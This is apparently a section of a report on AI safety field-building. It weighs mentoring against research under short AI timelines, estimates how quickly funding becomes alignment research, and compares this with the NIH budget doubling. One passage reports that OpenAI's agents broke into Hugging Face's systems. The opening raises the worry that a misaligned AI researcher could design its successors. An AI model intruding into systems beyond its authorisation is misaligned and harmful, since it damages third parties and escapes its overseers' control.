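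The deadline also doesn't quite coincide with the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could do everything a company needs to build stronger AI while people still have useful work to do in alignment, where results are hard to score. But Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align it. If a misaligned one starts designing its successors, later human research may come too late to help.

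Suppose the deadline comes in late 2027, when the superhuman AI researcher arrives. A fellow who starts at MATS in January 2027 would not work independently until January 2028, or make up for the mentor's time until that April. The mentoring would therefore be worthwhile only if the fellow produced something useful during training.

But the mentor doesn't know the deadline. If it is either one or three years away, mentoring a fellow who produces nothing during training loses 0.06 mentor-years with a one-year deadline and gains 0.42 with a three-year deadline. Mentoring therefore breaks even on average when the chance of a three-year deadline is one in eight, and gains when it is higher. If the chance of a one-year deadline were 65%, the top of the AI Futures range, the average gain would still be 0.11 mentor-years, nearly twice the cost.

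### Mentoring or research?

The case for putting research first is strongest for people who expect to hand alignment research over to AI soon. Jan Leike, who helps lead alignment research at Anthropic, calls the first system good enough for this an "alignment MVP", short for minimum viable product. On this plan, human research matters most before the handover, and an already productive researcher can do more by then than a beginner. Employers who hire only people who can work alone act as if they accept this reasoning, whatever they think about timelines.

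Kidd mostly draws a different conclusion. He compares MATS to an index fund because it spreads its bets across many forecasts and research directions. He wants MATS to care most about scenarios in which advanced AI arrives before 2033, because they leave less time to prepare. But he still supports work that would take people decades, because AI might do it in a short period, and the further people have taken the work by then, the easier it will be to hand over.

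In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya Bergal, who funds training programs at Coefficient Giving, argues that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to join the field adds a whole second career's worth of work. A deadline weakens the argument, because the friend then contributes a few years instead of a career. Bergal replies that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so she thinks most training still looks very good even on very short timelines. She makes an exception for programs aimed at much younger people, such as high school students.

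Bergal's figure is reasonable for first output by the faster trainees but optimistic for independent work, which the typical MATS fellow reaches 14 to 20 months after the application deadline. She may also count more kinds of work as useful, since many of the programs she funds prepare people for jobs in policy or communications.

The direct evidence for her position comes from surveys of people already working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so. In 2023, 60% of respondents put a program her team funds among the four biggest influences on their career. This suggests that programs change what people do, but the survey mostly reached people for whom the programs had worked, and a funder ran it. It also can't show whether a respondent would otherwise have entered the field six months later or never, which determines whether the mentoring was worth much under the deadline test.

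One reader of Bergal's post would already start cutting back on the early stages of training. This reader expects AI to beat top experts in 2028 and guesses that half of the people who start on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI at research. If half of all trainees contribute nothing, the break-even point in the example moves only from 1.25 years to 1.5, so the reader's argument depends much more on the 2028 date than on the guess about how many people fall behind. The argument also applies mainly to beginners, who have the most left to learn.

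Another reader objected that very little of the field's impact comes from research, and that people do more good by helping others understand what is happening with AI. If so, the test leaves out most of what trainees contribute. 80,000 Hours partly agrees that the mix of fellows is wrong. It counts around 300 fellows in 2026 training for something other than research, compared with the 2,000 research fellows, and reports that organizations struggle to hire people to run the programs.

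80,000 Hours also argues that an hour spent building the field can enable many hours of research. It cites BlueDot, where a team of seven has reached more than 7,000 people. If the courses made each of the nearly 1,000 alumni with safety jobs 10% more likely to join the field, they would have added the equivalent of almost 100 careers. The 10% is an assumption, but even a much lower figure would be impressive for seven people. BlueDot mostly teaches in groups, though, so the example is less relevant to an alignment researcher who gives a single fellow 40 hours.

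Training can also bring the deadline closer if trainees go on to make AI more powerful. In data on MATS alumni, eight work in safety for every one who works on advancing AI capabilities. Because far fewer people work on safety, one more safety researcher probably matters more than one more capabilities researcher, so this ratio looks favorable. Some critics count the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic among the results of early efforts to interest people in AI risk. Bergal answers that those efforts also produced the movement that worries about these risks, and that newcomers can speed up AI far less now that so much money is going into it.

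Funders can plan for different dates. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Claire Zabel leads a team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across timelines. A mentor can likewise plan for short timelines by taking a fellow who will produce useful results within months and leaving slower trainees to universities.

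### If AI development slows down

The AI Futures forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If companies or governments do, the deadline comes later and training becomes more valuable. In the example, each extra year before the deadline adds 0.24 mentor-years per trained fellow.

People at leading AI companies have shown interest in a slowdown. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of these companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. Anthropic will wait 14 days as a trial.

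Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They use the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation.

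Delays this short make little difference to training. If the deadline is a year away and moves back two months, a fellow who produces nothing during training would still be about a month short of making up for the mentor's time. A delay of 126 days would get the fellow just past that point. Amodei hopes pacing will add a year or two, which would matter much more. One extra year would turn a loss of 0.06 mentor-years into a gain of 0.18, and two would make it a gain of 0.42. Gould and Bostock don't think the current proposals would add that much time.

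The AI Futures Project proposes a far longer slowdown, which would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years, and that the US lead over China is too short to allow this without an international agreement. No such agreement exists, so a program that trains people only for a 2040 deadline depends on one that may never be reached.

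Someone who favors a slowdown still has a reason to train people now, because extra time is more useful if there are enough researchers to use it. At 21% a year, the number of mentors would grow about elevenfold over the 13 years to 2040. If training took half as long from the start and the number of mentors grew at the equation's 29% a year, the increase would be about 26-fold. A student who starts a PhD in 2027 and graduates in 2033 would still have almost seven years to do research and train others before 2040.

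## How fast extra funding becomes research

A $10 million donation to alignment research in December 2026 could produce extra results by spring 2027 if it pays for computing that existing researchers need. If it pays for new PhD students instead, their first papers would probably appear between September 2028 and September 2029. The AI Futures forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher before then.

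The donor may also lose time choosing a recipient. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for policy proposals that offered about $10 million, told applicants to expect a first reply within four weeks and a decision within eight. A donor who already trusts an organization can skip this step.

### Where $10 million could go

The delays below are measured from the day the recipient gets the money. They are estimates based on the program schedules and training delays in earlier sections.

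| Use | What $10 million buys | First extra result | Independent work by new researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for existing teams | 625 researcher-months at $16,000 | 1–6 months | none |
| Experienced alignment researchers | 20–33 years of salary | 6–12 months | 3–6 months, but many leave similar jobs |
| Experts from other fields | about 45 years of pay | 12–17 months | 17–26 months |
| Research managers | about 64 years of salary | 6–12 months, through the fellows they help | none directly |
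| Fellowship places | 100–150 places | about 15 months | 15–21 months |
| New PhD students | about 17 students | 21–33 months | 4–6 years |
| A new organization | ten people for four years | 12–24 months | depends on whom it hires |

Extra funding can be spent fastest on computing because it requires no new people. Split among the roughly 600 full-time technical safety staff in the 2025 headcount, $10 million would give each person about $17,000, close to one month's computing allowance for a technical fellow at MATS this winter. The field could probably use that much now, though it might not have a year ago. In January 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS fellows had $12,000 each for computing and that most spent far less. This winter's allowance is four times as large over three months, and some fellows in the cohort that started in January 2026 spent over $40,000.

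Researchers who need smaller amounts can apply for them directly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service for safety research on models that anyone can download. Alternatively, $10 million would pay for about 555 runs like the one in which Anthropic's agents outperformed two researchers, which cost $18,000. But people would have to design 555 good tests and check the results.

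Experienced researchers can also produce results quickly, but hiring them may add little to the field. Kidd says METR pays more than $300,000 for most roles, and its highest advertised salary is $503,000. Suppose the grant pays for 20 people for a year, at about $500,000 each. If 12 of them leave other alignment jobs and their old employers can't replace them, the field gains only eight researchers, at $1.25 million each.

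Experts from other fields do add to the total. Pay for the MATS Residency has a midpoint of $220,000 a year, so the grant would cover about 45 years of residents' pay, not counting computing costs or up to $25,000 per resident for relocation. Applications next open in March 2027, and those residents would start around August if MATS keeps to the pace of its first round. But MATS limits the program to 30 residents a year, so extra money adds residents only if MATS raises that limit or lacks the funds to reach it.

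The grant is far too large to spend on research managers alone. If each manager supports 30 fellows a year, 64 managers could support about 1,900, nearly as many as the whole field trains in 2026. Programs also need time to recruit. MATS's August job advertisement, *Recruiting Lead*, describes plans to double the team and fill more than 40 roles a year, but MATS was still looking for someone to run the hiring.

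A three-month MATS fellowship costs $19,200 for the stipend, up to $48,000 for computing and about $5,200 for a research manager. If fellows use the full computing budget, and housing, meals, travel and offices bring the total to $100,000 each, a $10 million grant pays for 100 places. If they use only $12,000 of computing each, it pays for about 150. MATS describes its cohorts as having over 100 fellows and over 50 mentors, so 100 extra places would need roughly 50 more mentors, or more hours from the existing ones.

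A donor could shorten the wait by funding people MATS has already assessed. If this winter's waitlist is about as long as the summer's and MATS can find mentors and housing, a gift in early December could let some waitlisted applicants start on January 19. They would typically have a publication by about November 2027, four or five months earlier than fellows who apply in January.

The PhD figure assumes $100,000 a year for stipend, tuition and other costs over 5.7 years. Missing this December's application deadlines would add another year to the delay. Paying students already in machine learning programs to work on alignment would be much faster, as long as their supervisors agree and someone can advise them on the topic.

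The table's assumed cost for a new organization is $250,000 per person per year, including overheads. The organization could produce its first result within a year if the founders already have a project, but they may spend much of that year hiring and setting up.

### When US medical research money doubled

The experience of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of basic biological research, is a warning about spending increases this fast. The NIH budget rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, put the increase at 76% after adjusting for general inflation, or 66% after adjusting for biomedical research costs, which rose faster.

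Freeman and Van Reenen found no clear evidence that research output rose to match the doubling in funding. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year grew steadily, and biology and medicine did not gain a larger share of the country's scientific articles. They also cite a study comparing scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant with those who narrowly missed one. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, though the effect was larger for younger scientists. Some of those who missed out presumably found money elsewhere. Nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and the extra money may have improved the quality of the papers.

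The figures for new projects funded through the NIH's main grant for individual scientists show where some of the money went.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

Between 1997 and 2003, as the budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) doubled, the number of awards rose by 30% and their average size rose by 59% before adjusting for inflation. After 2003, the budget stopped keeping up with inflation. By 2006, the NIH was making only 4% more of these awards than before the doubling but receiving 50% more applications. Scientists who feared losing their laboratories applied more often, which took time from research and from reviewing other people's proposals.

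The doubling also drew in junior people faster than it created senior posts. One chart in the chapter shows the number of postdocs rising quickly while the number of principal investigators, who run laboratories, barely changed. Another count shows a smaller gap, with postdocs up 18% and senior faculty up 13%. Much of the increase in postdocs came from foreign-born scientists, about half of whom had trained outside the US. Laboratories could therefore expand before American universities had trained more people, but the new postdocs later competed for grants that were getting harder to win.

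Freeman and Van Reenen explain the problem with an equation for the size of a field:

researchers this year = newcomers + (1 − share who leave) × researchers last year

A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers that loses 5% a year needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 researchers in five years by growing by 200 a year, it needs 250 newcomers in the first year and 290 in the fifth. Once it stops growing, it needs only 100 a year, so almost two thirds of the places for newcomers disappear at once. If the field takes ten years to double, it needs 195 newcomers in the last year, so the drop to 100 is smaller.

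Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady growth because they assume that disruption rises faster than the rate of expansion, so that opening five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as opening one. This seems reasonable for alignment too, since each new team needs attention from the same few experienced people.

But their advice is for a government that wants a permanently larger research workforce. If alignment research stops affecting the outcome in 2029, a field that grows efficiently until 2036 will have grown too slowly. A donor who expects a deadline that soon could accept much more waste in exchange for speed. A deadline also weakens their recommendation to favor younger scientists over equally good older ones. The recommendation assumes that younger scientists have more years left to use what they learn, but if the deadline is three years away, a 30-year-old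 and a 55-year-old have the same amount of time.

### Higher pay instead of more research

Extra money can also go to people who would have done the same work anyway. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, notes that most research spending goes to salaries and that higher pay does little to increase the supply of research workers. Using US survey data on wages, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research this spending produces may be 30% to 50% too high. If the same were true of alignment, the $10 million grant would produce only as much research as the donor expected $6.7 to $7.7 million to produce.

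A single organization can have the same problem. Suppose a nonprofit with 20 researchers raises everyone's pay by $150,000 a year to compete with AI companies, which costs $3 million a year in total. If two people stay who would otherwise have left research, the raise costs $1.5 million for each researcher-year it keeps. The other 18 earn more but do no more work. The raise may still be worthwhile if the two people supervise everyone else.

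Goolsbee also concluded that higher wages lead private firms to do less research. By contrast, ITIF's *five free market myths about increasing federal research funding* (2021), an article from a technology policy think tank, cites a study that found an extra dollar of publicly funded research led to 27 cents of extra private research spending. Both findings could be right, because if wages have risen, firms can spend more on research while employing fewer researchers.

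Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, criticized the US government for subsidizing firms' demand for scientists without checking whether universities would train more. A donor who pays for alignment jobs but not for training could make the same mistake.

The NIH dominates the market for biomedical researchers, whereas alignment employs few people compared with the huge machine learning workforce it can hire from. An alignment group can hire from this workforce at the going rate without noticeably raising wages across it. A machine learning professor might be ready for independent alignment work in 9 to 18 months, so the supply of researchers can respond to extra funding much faster than if the field had to train everyone from scratch.

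Salaries are high, however. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd guessed that mid-level and senior staff at leading AI companies earn over $1 million a year, even on safety teams, and that junior engineers earn about $350,000. He thought the nonprofit FAR.AI paid its research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000, though it might have raised this since. He had no private data, but if he is roughly right, $10 million would cover a year's salary for 60 to 100 researchers at FAR.AI, or about ten mid-level or senior staff at a leading AI company.

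Money can therefore bring in machine learning researchers within a year or two, but can do little in that time to increase the number of people who already know how to lead alignment research. Goolsbee's result probably applies fully to this group, because employers mostly bid against each other for the same people.

### Short of money or short of people?

Beth Barnes of METR wants more money for the field as a whole, even though METR is one of several well-funded groups that struggle to fill senior posts. According to 金融界, she thinks a rational society would spend a larger share of its AI investment on governance, safety evaluations and research into risks. People who think the field has enough money usually point to those hard-to-fill posts.

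Recent fellowship graduates may have the opposite impression, because there are few junior jobs. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organizations on June 17. Only 6%, or about four roles, were open to people early in their careers, while 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count understates the number of openings because it leaves out AI companies and jobs that organizations never advertise. Still, four junior roles are very few for a field that trains about 2,000 research fellows a year.

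Both accounts can be true because money is plentiful relative to the number of senior researchers but scarce relative to the number of junior ones. An organization may have $500,000 to hire someone who can lead a project, yet refuse to spend $150,000 on a beginner because it has no one to supervise them. It may refuse even if a donor offers to pay the beginner's salary.

Extra money can still create junior jobs where supervision is available, such as at large organizations where only headcount limits prevent hiring. A fellowship gets around those limits because the organization doesn't have to employ the fellow. A donor could fund longer fellowships, lasting a year or two.

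Some kinds of work can also be short of money when others are not. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that Coefficient Giving provides well over half of philanthropic funding for AI safety. It also says that Coefficient Giving can't support some groups of projects because of constraints on its public position, so those projects may struggle even if the field has plenty of money overall. New research directions used to have a similar problem because funders preferred established ones. Kidd thinks this has improved, and praises Coefficient Giving for recently supporting many unusual ideas.

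A rejected grant application is weak evidence for or against a shortage of money, because the funder may have run out of money, doubted the applicant or had no time to look closely. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers, and they distribute hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Jake Mendel, who works on technical safety grants at Coefficient Giving, says that when his team isn't doing something people want, it's often because nobody has had time to think about it. Funders could help settle the question by reporting how many applications they would have accepted with twice the budget, and how many with twice the staff.

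### What funders expect next

Funders may soon have much more to give. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compares to four or five Gates Foundations. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public, which Anthropic has since done.

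One percent of that money would be $400 million a year. If it were spent on alignment training at $100,000 per place, it would pay for 4,000 fellows. At 40 mentor hours each, they would need 160,000 hours, or 1,600 mentors giving 100 hours apiece. That many mentors may exceed the total number of people working on existential risks from AI, so the field would run out of mentors well before it ran out of money.

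Coefficient Giving is already looking for people who can use larger sums. Its *Project Tailwind* invites founders to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, on the grounds that nobody is responsible for some critical problems. Coefficient Giving also supports established groups, and has granted $36 million to Redwood Research. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to investigate. Redwood could respond that summer because it had spent years building a team, and an equally large grant made after the break-in would have come too late to train one.

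Smaller donors can share the work of choosing projects through Lightcone Commons, a new platform run by the organization behind LessWrong. Donors rely on the same evaluators and split the cost of a grant. The platform has completed its first round. Sharing evaluators saves grantmakers' time, but the projects still need researchers.

The new money could also disappear quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. A commenter on a draft reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but the commenter would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that many of the field's main donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI, so their giving would probably fall at the same time. That could leave trainees in the same position as the postdocs who entered biomedicine during the NIH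 doubling.

Another commenter thought a crash might matter less because safety funding would be worth less if AI slowed down. This is probably true of funding for urgent work on the next generation of models. But a slowdown would also give new researchers more years to contribute, so training them would become more valuable just as the money for it ran out.

Donors can prepare for this by saving part of a grant. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest adding a reserve to research grants so that universities can keep people employed when spending levels off. In the earlier fellowship example, a reserve of about $2.9 million would pay six more months of stipend to the 75 out of 100 fellows who typically take an extension. If the reserve comes out of the same $10 million, the grant covers about 78 fellows instead of 100, but far fewer would have to stop halfway through their training.

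### Can money buy mentors' time?

The mentor's time would be a fairly small part of the cost of a fellowship, even at a high salary. A mentor who earns $300,000 to $500,000 for an 1,800-hour year costs about $170 to $280 an hour, so forty hours with a fellow would cost roughly $7,000 to $11,000. The rest of the fellowship would cost about $100,000. Mentors valued the time that research managers saved them at $690 an hour, and at that rate the forty hours would cost about $28,000.

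But paying mentors might not produce many more hours of mentoring. MATS already has more volunteers than it uses, so paying everyone who wants to mentor would mostly raise their incomes, as in Goolsbee's study. Payments would be more useful if they went only to people who turned MATS down for lack of time and whom it particularly wants, or to people who agree to take more fellows than before.

Employers are often a bigger obstacle than pay. An Anthropic researcher who earns over $1 million probably won't give up evenings for another $28,000, and Anthropic doesn't need the money either. If 100 mentors each spent another 100 working hours a year on mentoring, their employers would lose about 6% of those mentors' working time. Companies may agree to this because they hire many of the people their staff train. Persuading a company's research director to allow it could add more mentoring than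 a large grant.

Universities are easier to pay. A donor can cover part of a professor's salary so that the university hires someone else to teach a course. If this frees 150 hours, the professor could mentor three or four fellows without giving up any research. This works only for professors who know enough about alignment, or who have a colleague who does, and AI companies are hiring some of them away. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern AI as professors and students leave universities for these companies. As the title suggests, some people turn such jobs down, and a donor might keep them in teaching for much less than a company would pay.

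Money can free nonprofit researchers from fundraising. Suppose the head of a small group spends 180 hours a year, a tenth of her working time, applying for grants. A donor who guaranteed the group's budget for three years would free enough of her time to mentor four more fellows a year, at no extra pay.

A larger grant doesn't save time on proposals if other researchers have to compete harder for the remaining money. The US National Science Foundation tried to reduce this time by making larger awards. Freeman and Van Reenen report that its average award rose by 72% between 1997 and 2006, while the share of proposals it funded fell from 30% to 21%. Researchers who won an award had submitted 2.2 proposals on average, up from 1.7. So a donor would do better to promise funding for longer periods and tell applicants early if they have little chance.

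The most expensive option is to hire mentors away from AI companies. $10 million would pay for ten people for a year at $1 million each. If each spent half the year mentoring, they would provide 9,000 hours of mentoring. This is enough for 82 trainees at the 110 hours per trainee used in the deadline calculation, and their fellowship places would cost another $8.2 million.

The ten mentors would also give up five researcher-years of their own work. The 82 trainees would make up for this within about three months of finishing a year's training if all of them would otherwise have stayed out of the field, or in about a year if only a quarter would have. In the second case, the training produces a net gain in research only if the deadline is at least two years away, assuming the mentors' remaining research is as useful outside the company as inside.

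That last assumption is doubtful. The employers MATS interviewed said that some safety work, such as reducing harmful outputs without making a product worse at other tasks, can't be done outside leading AI companies. A researcher who leaves such a company may lose access to unreleased models and the chance to influence how the company trains them. Many company researchers already mentor for MATS while keeping their jobs, so a donor can usually get some of their time without their having to leave.

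People also move in the other direction. Larkin lists a new Anthropic Residency, which brings established technical leaders into the company for six weeks to six months. A professor who spent a semester there and returned to her university could supervise alignment students much better. If she stayed at Anthropic, her university would lose a supervisor, though Anthropic might gain one.

The donor could also pay for supervision after a fellowship, when it seems to be scarcest. Suppose a recent fellow earns $150,000 a year at a nonprofit and needs 90 hours of a senior researcher's time each year, at $280 an hour. The salary and supervision would cost about $175,000 a year, so the $10 million would support 28 people for two years. That is far fewer than 100 fellowship places, and it would take about 5,000 mentor hours instead of 4,000. But the nonprofit could use the supervision payment to hire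 someone for the senior researcher's other duties, and the 28 people would have time to learn to work independently. If most of the 100 fellows would finish with a paper but no job, the smaller group could well produce more research.
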